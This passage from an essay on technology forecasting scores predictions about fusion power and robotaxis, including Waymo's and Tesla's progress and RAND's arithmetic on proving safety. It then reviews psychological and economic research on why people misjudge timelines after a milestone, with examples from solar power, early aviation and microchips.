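News coverage can also change the meaning of a date. On 2 December 2026, the European Commission published a fusion strategy with a deadline of 2034. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils fusion energy roadmap* (2026) carried a headline "pledging power plants and pilot facilities by 2034". Feore explains that the deadline is for the regulations, industry and finance that companies would need to build plants, not for generating electricity.

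### Scoring the forecasts

No commercial fusion plant has opened, but some of the nearer targets allow a score.

| Forecast | Target | Predicted | Reached | Timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US plan, 1976, middle schedule | Demonstration plant, if budgets rose | 1998 | Not reached | At least −28 years, but the budgets never came |
| NIF's ignition campaign, begun 2006 | Scientific gain above 1 | 2012 | 2022 | −10 years |
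| ITER partners, 2006 | First plasma | 2016 | Not reached | At least −10 years |
| Commonwealth Fusion Systems | SPARC in operation | 2025 | Not reached | At least −1 year |

All four were too early, but they are well-known cases, and some smaller targets that never make headlines have gone well. In late November 2026, ITER's crew lowered the seventh of nine sections of the reactor vessel into place, with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule. Its planners had some experience from the first six sections, whereas nobody has yet bred the tritium a reactor needs or replaced the walls of a working fusion plant.

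## Demonstration versus reliability: self-driving cars

Cars could drive themselves decades ago, whereas no fusion machine has yet supplied electricity. Developers have spent most of the time since trying to make cars drive themselves without serious mistakes. In 1987 Ernst Dickmanns's team in Munich sent a van 20 kilometres along a public motorway at 90 kilometres an hour while the people inside kept their hands off the controls, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks recalled in 2018. The headline milestones came later, in three races that DARPA held between 2004 and 2007.

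### The DARPA races

In March 2004, 15 vehicles set out on a 142-mile course through the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best covered 7.4 miles. In October 2005, five of 23 vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's Stanley won in just under seven hours. The best distance rose almost 18-fold in 19 months.

The desert race tested whether a vehicle could stay on a rough track and avoid obstacles. DARPA kept other traffic off the course and gave each team a list of GPS waypoints two hours before the start. Staff in a chase vehicle could pause any robot about to meet another.

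The 2007 race, held on a closed air base in California, added traffic. The robots had to merge, park and take turns at junctions among several dozen cars with professional drivers. Six of the 11 starters finished, and Carnegie Mellon University's Boss won, averaging about 14 miles an hour over roughly 60 miles. The course had no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights, and the teams received a map of the roads in advance.

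### The forecasts

Two months after that race, General Motors, which had sponsored Boss, gave a date for the arrival of self-driving cars. Google hired several of the races' leading engineers and started its own project in 2009, which became Waymo in 2016. Most of the famous forecasts came only after Google began its road tests.

| Date | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
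| January 2008 | General Motors | Driverless cars on the road around 2018 | None on sale; its taxi company, Cruise, carried passengers without drivers in 2022–23 |
| September 2012 | Sergey Brin, Google | Ordinary people can use self-driving cars within five years | Waymo opened a driverless service to the public near Phoenix in October 2020 |
| 2016 | BI Intelligence, market analysts | 10 million self-driving cars by 2020 | Depends on the definition |
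| August 2016 | Ford | Mass-produced taxis without steering wheels or pedals by 2021 | Ford never sold any and closed its self-driving venture in 2022 |
| September 2016 | John Zimmer, Lyft | Most Lyft rides in self-driving cars within five years; private car ownership almost over in big US cities by 2025 | Neither has happened |
| October 2016 | Elon Musk, Tesla | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not make the trip by then |
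| March 2018 | Waymo | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of the start of production in 2020, enough for a million trips a day | Just over half a million trips a week |
| April 2019 | Elon Musk, Tesla | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | None in 2020; small fleets now |

BI Intelligence counted any car that could steer, accelerate and brake with limited help from the driver. Many ordinary cars with motorway assistance met that definition, so the forecast may well have come true. Readers who saw only the headline would have imagined cars that needed less help from the driver.

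Google's best evidence in 2012 was that its cars had driven 300,000 miles under computer control without an accident. Americans have about 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles, so an average driver would have a 57 per cent chance of covering the same distance without one. Google's cars also had trained drivers ready to take over.

By the time Ford and Lyft gave their dates, Google had told California's regulator how often those drivers took over for a reportable reason. They did so about once every 1,200 miles in the 14 months to November 2015 and once every 5,100 miles in 2016, a fourfold improvement. If Waymo had kept improving at that pace, it would have reached 500,000 miles between takeovers in about 2020. Instead, it reached 5,600 miles in 2017, 11,000 in 2018 and 13,200 in 2019. These numbers are a rough guide, because companies decided for themselves which takeovers to report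 and moved their tests to harder streets, but they suggest that rapid early progress was a poor basis for predicting a date.

### Why the last failures take longest

Rare failures are harder to find than common ones, which engineers see every day and can quickly check that they have fixed. If a car can't handle 1,000 kinds of odd situation, and each occurs once every ten million miles, the car will meet one of them every 10,000 miles on average, which is far too often for a driverless taxi.

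Google's fleet drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015. On these assumptions, it would have met about 130 such situations, of roughly 122 different kinds. If engineers had fixed the car's handling of every kind it met, they would have cut the failure rate by only 12 per cent. Progress can be faster than this, because a fix for one situation often helps with similar ones, and engineers can simulate situations the cars haven't met. But simulation helps only with situations that somebody has thought of or recorded.

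Some failures appear only when there are many cars. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals. The company had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation to a remote worker. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). A small test fleet would probably never have exposed the problem.

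Human drivers also set a high standard. Americans drive about 92 million miles for every road death and about 1.3 million for every reported injury. Someone who drives 13,000 miles a year averages one reported crash about every 40 years. These averages include drunk and exhausted drivers, so a careful driver does better.

### How many miles show that a car is safe

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of RAND calculated how many miles driverless cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than human drivers do. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads.

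If a car has that death rate, its chance of completing one mile without a death is 1 − 0.0000000109. Its chance of completing n miles is that number multiplied by itself n times. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that a car with the human death rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

(1 − 0.0000000109)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − 0.0000000109) ≈ 3.0 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

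A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years.

This distance is the minimum because the test allows no deaths. Even a car twice as safe as human drivers would have a 78 per cent chance of at least one death over that distance, and so of failing the test. Allowing one death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. A company would need to drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that its cars were 20 per cent safer than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that no company could prove its cars' safety in this way before releasing them.

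The calculation also assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes during the test. The safety researcher Lorenzo Strigini makes this point in a mailing-list exchange quoted in Jones (2025), *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Waymo updates its software and moves into new cities, so miles driven last year are only partial evidence about this year's cars.

A company can start service before driving 275 million miles, as Waymo did near Phoenix in 2020 after driving only a small fraction of that distance. Injuries are much more common than deaths, so 3.9 million miles without one would show that a car's injury rate is no worse than the human rate. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that an early release might save lives by helping the cars improve faster, although a bad crash could turn the public against them and stop the industry.

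Evidence that self-driving cars are dangerous can appear after far fewer miles than it takes to show that they are safe. Uber's test cars had driven roughly three million miles when one killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. At the death rate for human drivers, the chance of a death in that distance is about 3 per cent. Uber stopped testing for months and gave up its self-driving unit in 2020. After a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, General Motors suspended the service and closed it a year later.

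### Maps, remote help and one city at a time

When Brin made his forecast, most people thought of a self-driving car as a family car that would go anywhere. Engineers use the term Level 5 for a car that needs no human driver in any place or weather, and Brooks notes that nobody claims to have one. Robotaxi companies aim for Level 4, which means the car needs no driver within a chosen area and under chosen conditions.

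A self-driving taxi service can avoid many of the rare situations that a car meant to drive anywhere would face, because the company can map every street beforehand, leave out difficult ones and stop the service in a storm. It can also spread the cost of expensive sensors over many paying passengers, which a family can't do.

The cars still need some help from people. When a car needs guidance, a remote worker can look through its cameras and tell it what to do, but the car still steers itself. Brooks wrote in January that people believed this happened every few miles. California's data suggest it is much rarer. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo's remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, or about once every 200 miles. The two figures may not count the same events, since a car can get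 advice without stopping.

If each stop took five minutes of a worker's time, six people on duty could handle the average load in California. That is a small staff for a fleet that gives about 300,000 rides a week, but the power cut showed that planning for the average load is a mistake.

Waymo opens each city in stages. It maps the streets, tests with a specialist at the wheel, carries its own employees, then admits people from a waiting list and finally anyone with the app. Near Phoenix, Waymo took three and a half years to go from its first outside passengers, who rode with a safety driver, to a driverless service for everyone. In Houston the last stage, from waiting list to everyone, took six months in 2026. In Tampa that stage took six weeks, from early September (Compton, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*, 2026) to the announcement on 14 October (Waymo,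 *From the road*, 2026). So the company seems to reuse much of what it learns, although each city still needs its own maps, depots and permission. Progress is slower where a city or state has no rules for robotaxis.

### Robotaxis in late 2026

| Operator | Where | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 15 US cities | Over half a million trips and about 6 million driverless miles a week |
| Tesla | Texas cities including Austin, Dallas and Houston; Miami from 10 December | 10 million autonomous miles in total, an unknown share of them with a safety monitor |
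| Zoox, owned by Amazon | Parts of Las Vegas and San Francisco (January 2026) | Free rides for approved applicants |
| Baidu's Apollo Go | Mainly Chinese cities | 250,000 driverless rides a week (October 2025) |

Counting the cities where Waymo operates makes its spread look more even than it is. *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?* (Herger, 2026) cites Bloomberg estimates of more than 1,200 Waymo cars around San Francisco and only dozens in Denver.

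Waymo now has enough miles for a serious comparison of injuries. It reports over 270 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas by the end of June 2026, with 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had. Its figures imply about 185 such crashes instead of about 1,026, a difference too large for chance to explain. An earlier comparison in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* covered 56.7 million miles to January 2025 and found 85 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries. Waymo's staff made both comparisons and had to choose which human drivers to compare with, but a somewhat different choice would be unlikely to reverse such a large difference.

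There is much less evidence on deaths. Human drivers would cause about three deaths in 270 million miles, too few for a firm comparison. A Waymo was involved in a fatal crash in January 2025, when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including the empty Waymo, and a person died. RAND's benchmark includes every road death, whoever was to blame. But Waymo now drives six million miles a week, enough to cover RAND's 275 million miles in less than a year.

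Rare situations still cause trouble for self-driving cars. On 11 November 2026, California's regulator barred Waymo from the state's freeways because its cars kept driving into construction zones. In one case, three cars entered a closed section of Highway 101 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). No one was hurt. Waymo then suspended all US freeway driving, which it had allowed in only five of its operating areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). It was the company's second freeway halt in California that year.

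Tesla's record is too short to judge, because average human drivers would have only about two reported crashes in a million miles. James (2026) reports in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* that Tesla had driven 380,000 miles without a monitor in the car by late July and over a million by 3 September. Tesla drove more miles than Waymo in Austin for one week in October, but Lambert (2026) points out in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo* that Waymo drove seven times as many nationally. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles on 2 December without explaining how many were unsupervised.

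Demand looks strong, but nobody has shown that the business is profitable. Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that the Alphabet division that contains Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026. Part of that loss came from other ventures. In California, Waymo drove 47.9 per cent of its miles that quarter without a passenger.

### Which forecasts were only early

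Brin's forecast was three years too early but otherwise holds up well. Ordinary people can ride in driverless cars, though in 2020 they could do so only near Phoenix. Waymo's 2018 forecast was also right about the kind of service, but it was badly wrong about the size. Waymo's half a million trips a week come to about 70,000 a day, a fourteenth of what the company had expected to be able to provide by about 2022.

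The million robotaxis Musk predicted are at least six years late. Tesla now runs cars without anyone at the controls, so the basic prediction was early rather than false. But Musk expected owners' cars to join the fleet after a software update, while Tesla has built its service with its own cars, and his original plan for reaching a million may never work.

Ford did not meet its own forecast, but Zoox and Tesla have since put taxis without steering wheels on the road, so the idea was premature. Ford became unwilling to keep funding the work, as did Uber and General Motors. Waymo kept its funding because Alphabet could afford 17 years of losses, and outside investors contributed to a $16 billion round in February 2026. A forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have expected some company to succeed without knowing which one.

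Zimmer's forecast about car ownership was wrong. Robotaxis provide a tiny fraction of the hundreds of millions of car trips Americans make each day, and people can use a good taxi service and still keep their cars. Lyft's forecast about its own rides may yet come true, since Waymo planned to offer rides in Nashville through Lyft in 2026, but it depended on companies Lyft didn't control.

Waymo has made another forecast that looks too early. Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) said the company was on course for a million rides a week by the end of 2026. Rides had doubled from 250,000 a week in April 2025 to 500,000 in March 2026, and another doubling at that pace would have brought them to a million in about February 2027, only slightly later than the target. In November 2026, however, a spokesperson still put the figure at "over half a million". The forecasting company FutureSearch estimates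 that the real figure is between 550,000 and 700,000 and considers a million by the end of the year very unlikely.

### Rodney Brooks's dated predictions

On 1 January 2018 Brooks published a list of predictions and promised to score them every year until 2050. Many take the form "no earlier than" a given year, because he thought people underestimate how long adoption takes after a demonstration, and he wanted to predict sustainable businesses rather than prototypes.

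| Prediction | No earlier than | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxis in a major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2022 | Waymo exceeded this near Phoenix in 2020 |
| Such taxis in ten major US cities, with drivers using the cars at other times | 2025 | Waymo is in 15 cities, without the shared use |
| Taxis that stop anywhere within an area of a major US city | 2032 | Available in San Francisco since 2024 |
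| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Not yet |
| Driverless taxis on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, Massachusetts | 2035 | Not yet |

Brooks was too pessimistic about the best-known item. He acknowledges that Waymo's San Francisco service, which arrived eight years early, "looks and feels like" the one he had predicted for 2032. He puts it in a separate scoring category, "hemming and hawing", instead of counting it as a full miss, because remote workers help the cars and the cars don't always stop where a passenger wants.

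That is too generous to his forecast. His 2018 comment on the prediction compared the service with what Uber, Lyft and ordinary taxis offered, and a passenger in San Francisco now gets something close to that. Remote help still matters a great deal for profits, and Brooks is right that companies should disclose how often they need it. He applies the same strict standard to other people's forecasts. Of 20 forecasts by industry executives that he collected in 2017, 18 had fallen due by the end of 2025, and he says none has come true even now. Someone who accepted remote help might count a few of them as having come true late.

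He made a similar mistake this year. In January 2026 he wrote that Tesla was years away from any realistic deployment of a taxi without a steering wheel, and that he wouldn't be surprised if it never happened. Tesla's Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, now operates in Austin and Dallas. The fleet is still small, but most people would call this deployment.

Still, Brooks did much better than the executives on the speed of expansion. His method makes this easier, since a "no earlier than" date is wrong only if the event comes sooner, so a forecaster can play safe by choosing a distant year. His date for 50 cities is a harder test because it is near. In October 2026 Waymo listed 15 more American cities as its next locations. If it opens in all of them in 2027, it will be in 30 cities.

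## Why people infer too much from a success

Rodney Brooks chose late dates for his predictions because he thought people underestimate how long adoption takes after a demonstration. Philosophers, psychologists, economists and sociologists have all proposed reasons why people might underestimate this, but most of the experiments involve students or economic forecasters, and hardly anyone has tested people who forecast technology.

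### The first-step fallacy

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel coined the term "first-step fallacy" for the optimism of early AI researchers. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus took it up, and Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes his definition. It is the claim that AI researchers have, since their earliest programs, been moving along "a continuum at the end of which is AI", which makes even a trivial advance look like progress. Written out for technology in general, the reasoning goes:

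1. Engineers have done a small part of the task, or an easy version of it.
2. That success lies on a continuous path to the goal.
3. The methods behind the success will keep working along the whole path.
4. Therefore more work of the same kind will reach the goal.

The milestone establishes only the first premise. People easily take the second and third for granted, because calling something a first step assumes there is a last one. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a Moon landing. The climb does bring the monkey perhaps 20 metres closer to the Moon, which is 384,000 kilometres away, and a better climber would get closer still, but no monkey can climb higher than the top of the tree.

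Some first steps do lead to continuous progress, as the Wright brothers' first flight and the first nuclear reactor did. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, accepts that AI researchers must show they are not merely climbing a tree to reach the moon, and argues that they have already succeeded in part. Rapaport also objects when sceptics conclude that no method will ever do a job because no known method can. In 1965 Dreyfus claimed that computers would not be able to play chess well, and programmers proved him wrong.

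Dreyfus also objected to inferring too much from a record of failure. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, he criticised the British mathematician James Lighthill, who had recommended ending state funding for AI research because past optimistic predictions had all disappointed. Dreyfus argued that without a better account of the difficulty, Lighthill couldn't rule out that researchers would soon overcome it.

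The fallacy therefore shows only that an early success is insufficient evidence. The strength of that evidence depends on how often technologies that fail have similar early successes. Suppose 10 of every 100 technologies of some kind reach regular use, and all 10 pass a certain milestone on the way. If 45 of the other 90 also pass it, a technology that has passed it has a 10 in 55 (18 per cent) chance of reaching regular use. If only nine of the others pass it, the chance is 10 in 19 (53 per cent). A long run of improvements is usually better evidence than a single success, but it can't show whether there is an obstacle further along, as fusion researchers found when their tokamaks stopped setting records.

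None of this explains why people make the mistake. The main proposed explanations make different predictions, and researchers have tested them in different settings.

| Proposed cause | Expected effect on forecast dates | Where researchers have looked for it |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring base rates and the role of luck | Too early after a striking success | Judgements about people |
| Optimism about one's own work (the planning fallacy) | Too early, with or without a milestone | Students' assignments, engineers' repair schedules |
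| Overreaction to news | Too early after good news, too late after bad | Economic forecasts |
| Underestimating compound growth (exponential growth bias) | Too late | Exercises with growing quantities |
| Incentives to promise | Too early in public | Histories of particular technologies |

### Predictions as extreme as the evidence

The calculation above starts from the base rate of 10 in 100, but people readily ignore such figures. Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes an experiment in which participants read short descriptions of people and judged how likely each was to be an engineer rather than a lawyer. The experimenters told some participants that the descriptions came from a group of 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and told others that the group had 30 engineers and 70 lawyers.

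In the first condition, 70 per cent of the people were engineers and 30 per cent were lawyers, and in the second these proportions were reversed. The odds that a person was an engineer should therefore have been 5.44 times as high in the first condition, since (70 ÷ 30) ÷ (30 ÷ 70) is 5.44. For example, if a description fits engineers twice as well as lawyers, the probability that the person is an engineer is 82 per cent in the first condition and 46 per cent in the second. But participants gave essentially the same answers in both conditions. A rocket landing or a driverless car is vivid in the same way as these descriptions, and it may distract people from asking what became of similar projects.

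People make a related mistake when they predict quantities. In *On the Psychology of Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky found that people made predictions as extreme as their impressions of the evidence, with little allowance for how weakly the evidence predicted the outcome. In another experiment, participants read accounts of a student teacher giving a single practice lesson. Some rated the lesson against other lessons, while others predicted how the teacher would rank five years later. The two sets of scores matched, even though one lesson is weak evidence of how well someone will teach years later.

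Anyone who does exceptionally well on one occasion has probably had some luck, and will usually do less well the next time. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If both quantities are measured in standard deviations from the average, the best simple prediction is:

predicted result = correlation × observed result

Suppose the correlation between the quality of one lesson and a teacher's later performance is 0.3. If the lesson was two standard deviations above average, better than about 98 per cent of lessons, the teacher's predicted performance should be only 0.6 standard deviations above average, better than about 73 per cent of teachers.

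Milestones are almost always exceptional, because reporters cover the record attempt and the fastest year of progress. Google's test cars improved quickly in 2016 and much more slowly afterwards. The slowdown may have been regression to the mean, or the remaining driving problems may have been harder. Engineers also learn from each attempt, so the average result can rise, as it did at the Californian laser laboratory after its fusion success in 2022. The psychological research gives forecasters a reason to move their estimates towards the base rate, but they can't work out how far, because nobody knows the correlation between an early demonstration and later use.

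### Optimism about one's own work

Developers supply many of the dates that appear in the news, and people are poor at predicting how long their own work will take. People commit the planning fallacy when they believe their own project will go to plan despite knowing that most similar projects ran late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students in Canada when they would hand in their final-year theses. Four had still not finished two semesters later. The other 33 had expected to take 33.9 days on average and took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it possibly could, and fewer than half finished by that date.

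A second study covered smaller jobs, such as writing an essay or fixing a bicycle. For academic work, the students were on average 74 per cent sure of meeting their predicted dates, but met only 37 per cent of them. They were just as optimistic when the researchers told them the study would check their accuracy, so they were probably not just trying to look good.

Buehler and colleagues then asked 78 students to think aloud while predicting when they would finish an assignment. About 71 per cent of their thoughts concerned plans for the work, 7 per cent past experience, and only 3 per cent things that might go wrong. When asked about earlier delays, the students tended to blame passing circumstances outside their control. Just remembering the past did not seem to help, since those who finished on time were not significantly more likely to have mentioned it. But the bias disappeared in a further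 experiment when the researchers told students to connect their past experience with the new prediction.

This is probably the easiest of the psychological findings to apply to technology. *Backward planning*, a later paper on the same bias, cites similar results for personal, academic and work tasks. Buehler and colleagues also mention a 1970 study in which professional engineers consistently underestimated how long equipment overhauls at power stations would take. An overhaul, however, is much more familiar work than building the first fusion plant.

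The planning fallacy alone can't explain why forecasts would get worse after a milestone, because the students were too optimistic without one. A success might make forecasts worse by giving developers a detailed plan to think about, but none of these experiments tested that. The planning fallacy also doesn't explain optimism among outsiders. When Buehler and colleagues asked people to predict when someone else would finish, people predicted dates that were too late. Journalists and analysts might do the same, unless they get their dates from the developers.

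One remedy is to ignore the plan at first and see how long similar projects took. PMI's *Planning for the planning fallacy* describes how researchers have applied this to large projects by comparing predicted costs with actual ones. The method works best with many similar projects, but after a first success there may be none, and a developer can always argue that the available comparisons don't apply.

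### Do forecasters overreact to news?

None of the students had just received good news, but economists have a test of how forecasters respond to news, and it needs only a record of their forecasts. Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko developed it for average forecasts, and Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2020), in *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, applied it to individuals as well. The 2020 paper used 22 series of forecasts, of variables such as national output, unemployment and interest rates, from two American surveys that ran for various periods between 1968 and 2016. Each survey had about 40 forecasters or institutions at any one time.

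For each forecast, the test uses two numbers:

revision = new forecast − previous forecast for the same date

error = actual outcome − new forecast

A forecaster who responds correctly to news will sometimes raise a forecast too far and sometimes not far enough, so the revisions won't predict the errors. If outcomes tend to fall short of the forecast after upward revisions, the forecaster overreacted. Suppose an economist raises a growth forecast from 2 to 3 per cent. If growth averages 2.8 per cent after revisions like this one, the economist should have raised the forecast by 0.8 of a percentage point instead of 1.

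Individual forecasts of the money value of national output fit this example closely. For every extra point of upward revision, the outcome fell about 0.22 points further below the forecast. Forecasters appeared to overreact in 14 of the 22 series, and the result was statistically significant at the 5 per cent level in eight of them. But they clearly underreacted to news about unemployment and short-term interest rates.

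The average forecast, however, underreacted in 17 of the 22 series, significantly so in nine. Bordalo and colleagues explain this by supposing that each forecaster sees different, unreliable information. They estimate that forecasters react about 50 per cent too strongly. Suppose forecasters should move 20 per cent of the way their information suggests, but they all move 30 per cent. If the true change is a rise of one point, the average forecast rises by only about 0.3 points, because the errors in their information roughly cancel out. Each forecaster has overreacted to their own information, even though the average has moved much less than their combined information justifies.

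So a newspaper that quotes one excited expert may report an overreaction when the average forecast has barely moved. Averaging is a weaker safeguard after a milestone, because everyone sees the same announcement, and averaging won't help if they all overreact to it. Earlier research cited by Bordalo and colleagues found a similar pattern in the stock market. When analysts as a group raised their forecasts of companies' long-term earnings growth, disappointment tended to follow, whereas individual analysts underreacted to news when forecasting earnings one year ahead. Long-term growth is closer to what technology forecasters predict, but it is still very different from the date of a Mars landing.

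The test can show overreaction where there is none. If a forecaster mistakenly writes down too high a number, the mistake creates both an upward revision and an outcome below the forecast. Bordalo and colleagues guarded against this by comparing revisions for one date with errors for another, and still found overreaction. Forecasters may also have reasons to exaggerate. In a contest that rewards only the most accurate entry, a forecast that differs from the others can have a better chance of winning.

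Good news about a technology usually leads forecasters to choose an earlier date. If they overreact, the event will tend to come later than the revised date. This is hard to test because it requires enough revisions and outcomes. An economist can revise a forecast every quarter and learn the result within about a year, while a fusion power forecaster may wait decades for one result. NASA's Mars dates hardly moved after Apollo 11, so there is little reaction to measure in that case.

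### Growth that people underestimate

At least one well-known bias leads people to forecast developments too late. Psychologists have found since the 1970s that people who see the beginning of a rapidly growing series usually guess far too low when asked to predict its later values, an error called exponential growth bias. If something doubles every year, it grows to 32 times its original size in five years and 1,024 times in ten. Someone who expects it to keep adding the first year's increase would predict only 6 times its original size in five years and 11 times in ten.

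A forecast can show the bias and still be too optimistic about the next few years. Suppose a technology has 1,000 users and an enthusiast predicts that it will add 10,000 every year, while the real number doubles annually. After three years, the forecast is 31,000 users and the real number is 8,000. After six years, the forecast is 61,000 and the real number is 64,000. After ten years, the forecast is 101,000 and the real number is just over a million.

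This bias matters only where growth compounds and continues. It could lead people to underestimate a technology whose costs fall steadily, but people can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a few years of rapid growth will continue forever.

### Promises that bring in money

People can also give an early date without believing it. Buehler and colleagues note that promoters of large public projects may deliberately understate the time and cost to win political approval. Sociologists who study expectations in science and technology add that promises help determine what gets built. A promise attracts the money, staff and allies that engineers need. Funders expect results by the promised date, and rival projects have to offer something as good. Even if everyone privately adds a few years to each announced date, a promoter who gives an honest date may lose funding to a competitor.

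A milestone gives promoters an audience, so it is a good moment to ask for money. A White House aide expected NASA to use Apollo 11 this way. Promoters' spending may be a better guide to their beliefs than their forecasts. Boeing's reluctance to put its own money into a supersonic airliner suggests it had less confidence in that market than the official sales forecasts implied. Unlike most of the psychological evidence, these examples concern technology, but they are individual histories. To measure the effect of incentives, researchers would need to compare promoters with equally well-informed people who had nothing to gain.

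Even honest forecasters can produce a misleading public forecast if the most optimistic ones are the most likely to speak. Gwern argues in *Timing Technology* that a good idea attracts overoptimistic researchers and entrepreneurs long before its time. Suppose 20 engineers estimate when a product will be ready, and their errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of five years. The most optimistic estimate will typically be about nine years too early. The engineer who made it is also the most likely to start a company and give interviews, so the public may hear that date even though the group's estimates are unbiased on average.

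Gwern's main example is Stewart Brand's 1988 book about MIT's Media Lab. Researchers there foresaw much of the digital life of the following decades, but few of them made fortunes from it because their timing was off by some years. Gwern acknowledges that people remember successes and forget failures, which also limits how much readers can learn from a book whose predictions came true.

### The hype cycle and Amara's law

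Many people in the technology business summarise all this with the "hype cycle", a curve that Gartner, an American research and advisory company, has published since 1995. A trigger, often a demonstration, raises expectations to a peak. They collapse into a trough when early products disappoint, then recover slowly to a plateau as people learn what the technology is good for. Dreyfus described the first half of this curve 30 years earlier. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) quotes his remark that AI showed a pattern of "early, dramatic success followed by sudden unexpected difficulties". According to *AI prediction case study 2*, computer scientists of the time should have started watching to see whether that pattern continued.

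Others prefer Amara's law, named after the policy analyst Roy Amara, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* attributes the early disappointment to ordinary obstacles, such as purchasing rules, training and incompatible equipment. Designers of software that finds cavities in dental X-rays, for example, learned that dentists particularly valued coloured overlays to show patients, who often leave with a diagnosis but no treatment. The long-run effect exceeds expectations because many firms' improvements add up. Compressed music files worked well in the 1990s, but the streaming business also needed new licences, payment systems and devices.

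The hype cycle and Amara's law sound alike but need different tests. The hype cycle describes how expectations change over the years, so testing it requires repeated forecasts of the same thing. Amara's law compares forecasts made at one time for the near and the distant future. The invented user numbers above fit Amara's law without any peak or trough in enthusiasm.

Amara's law says that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. There is little systematic evidence for either half. Digitopoly supports the law with examples that all eventually succeeded, such as digital music and the internet. Supersonic airliners fit the first half but contradict the second, since half a century later they matter far less than people expected. Mullins found that forecasters were about as likely to be late as early, but this doesn't settle the matter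 because the finding is about when events happen, while the law is about the size of their effects.

The hype cycle has the same weakness. Robotaxis fit it fairly well, with bold forecasts around 2016, several expensive failures and then a growing service. But fusion has had more than one peak of excitement, and supersonic airliners never recovered from their trough. Gartner's analysts estimate how many years each technology needs to reach the plateau, and researchers could score those estimates like any other forecasts. The shape of the curve is less useful to a forecaster, because a technology that will recover can look the same in the trough as one that won't.

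## Milestones after which forecasts were too cautious

Forecasters can also expect far too little. In 2010, the International Energy Agency (IEA) predicted that the world would have 294 gigawatts of solar panels in 2030, according to The Breakthrough Institute's *Solar Power*. The world reached that level around the end of 2016, about 14 years earlier than predicted. By the end of 2025, it had about 2,800 gigawatts, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA* (2026).

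Forecasters did better on integrated circuits and DNA sequencing than their critics suggest. These critics, who think forecasters are too timid, often cite both technologies along with solar power and the aeroplane.

### Flight, chips and genomes

A famous New York Times editorial of 9 October 1903 suggested that engineers might need one million to ten million years to build a working flying machine. The Wright brothers flew 69 days later. Because the editorial came before their flight, it doesn't show how forecasters respond to a milestone.

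In an article of March 1904, Octave Chanute, an engineer and friend of the Wrights, expected aeroplanes to become fast and useful for sport, but not to become commercial carriers. He argued that doubling every dimension of an aircraft increases its weight eightfold but its wing area only fourfold, so large aircraft would be too heavy to fly. The geometry is correct, but lift also rises with the square of speed, so an aircraft that flies 41 per cent faster can carry twice the weight on each square foot of wing. The Wrights' 1903 machine carried about 1.5 pounds per square foot, and the DC-3 airliner of 1936 carried about 25.

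Chanute's forecast was nearly right for 30 years. The first scheduled airline to use aeroplanes opened in Florida in January 1914, carried one passenger at a time and closed within months. Later airlines mostly relied on mail contracts and subsidies until the DC-3 entered service. Manufacturers survived because armies bought tens of thousands of aircraft during the First World War.

The best-known forecast for integrated circuits was roughly right, but cautious in looking only ten years ahead. In April 1965 Gordon Moore, then at the chip maker Fairchild, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year and reach 65,000 by 1975. This was a little high, and in 1975 he changed the rate to a doubling every two years, which over another 40 years meant a millionfold increase. *How predictable is technological progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2015) uses data in which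 the price of a transistor fell by 39 per cent a year over 37 years, or by a factor of roughly 100 million in all.

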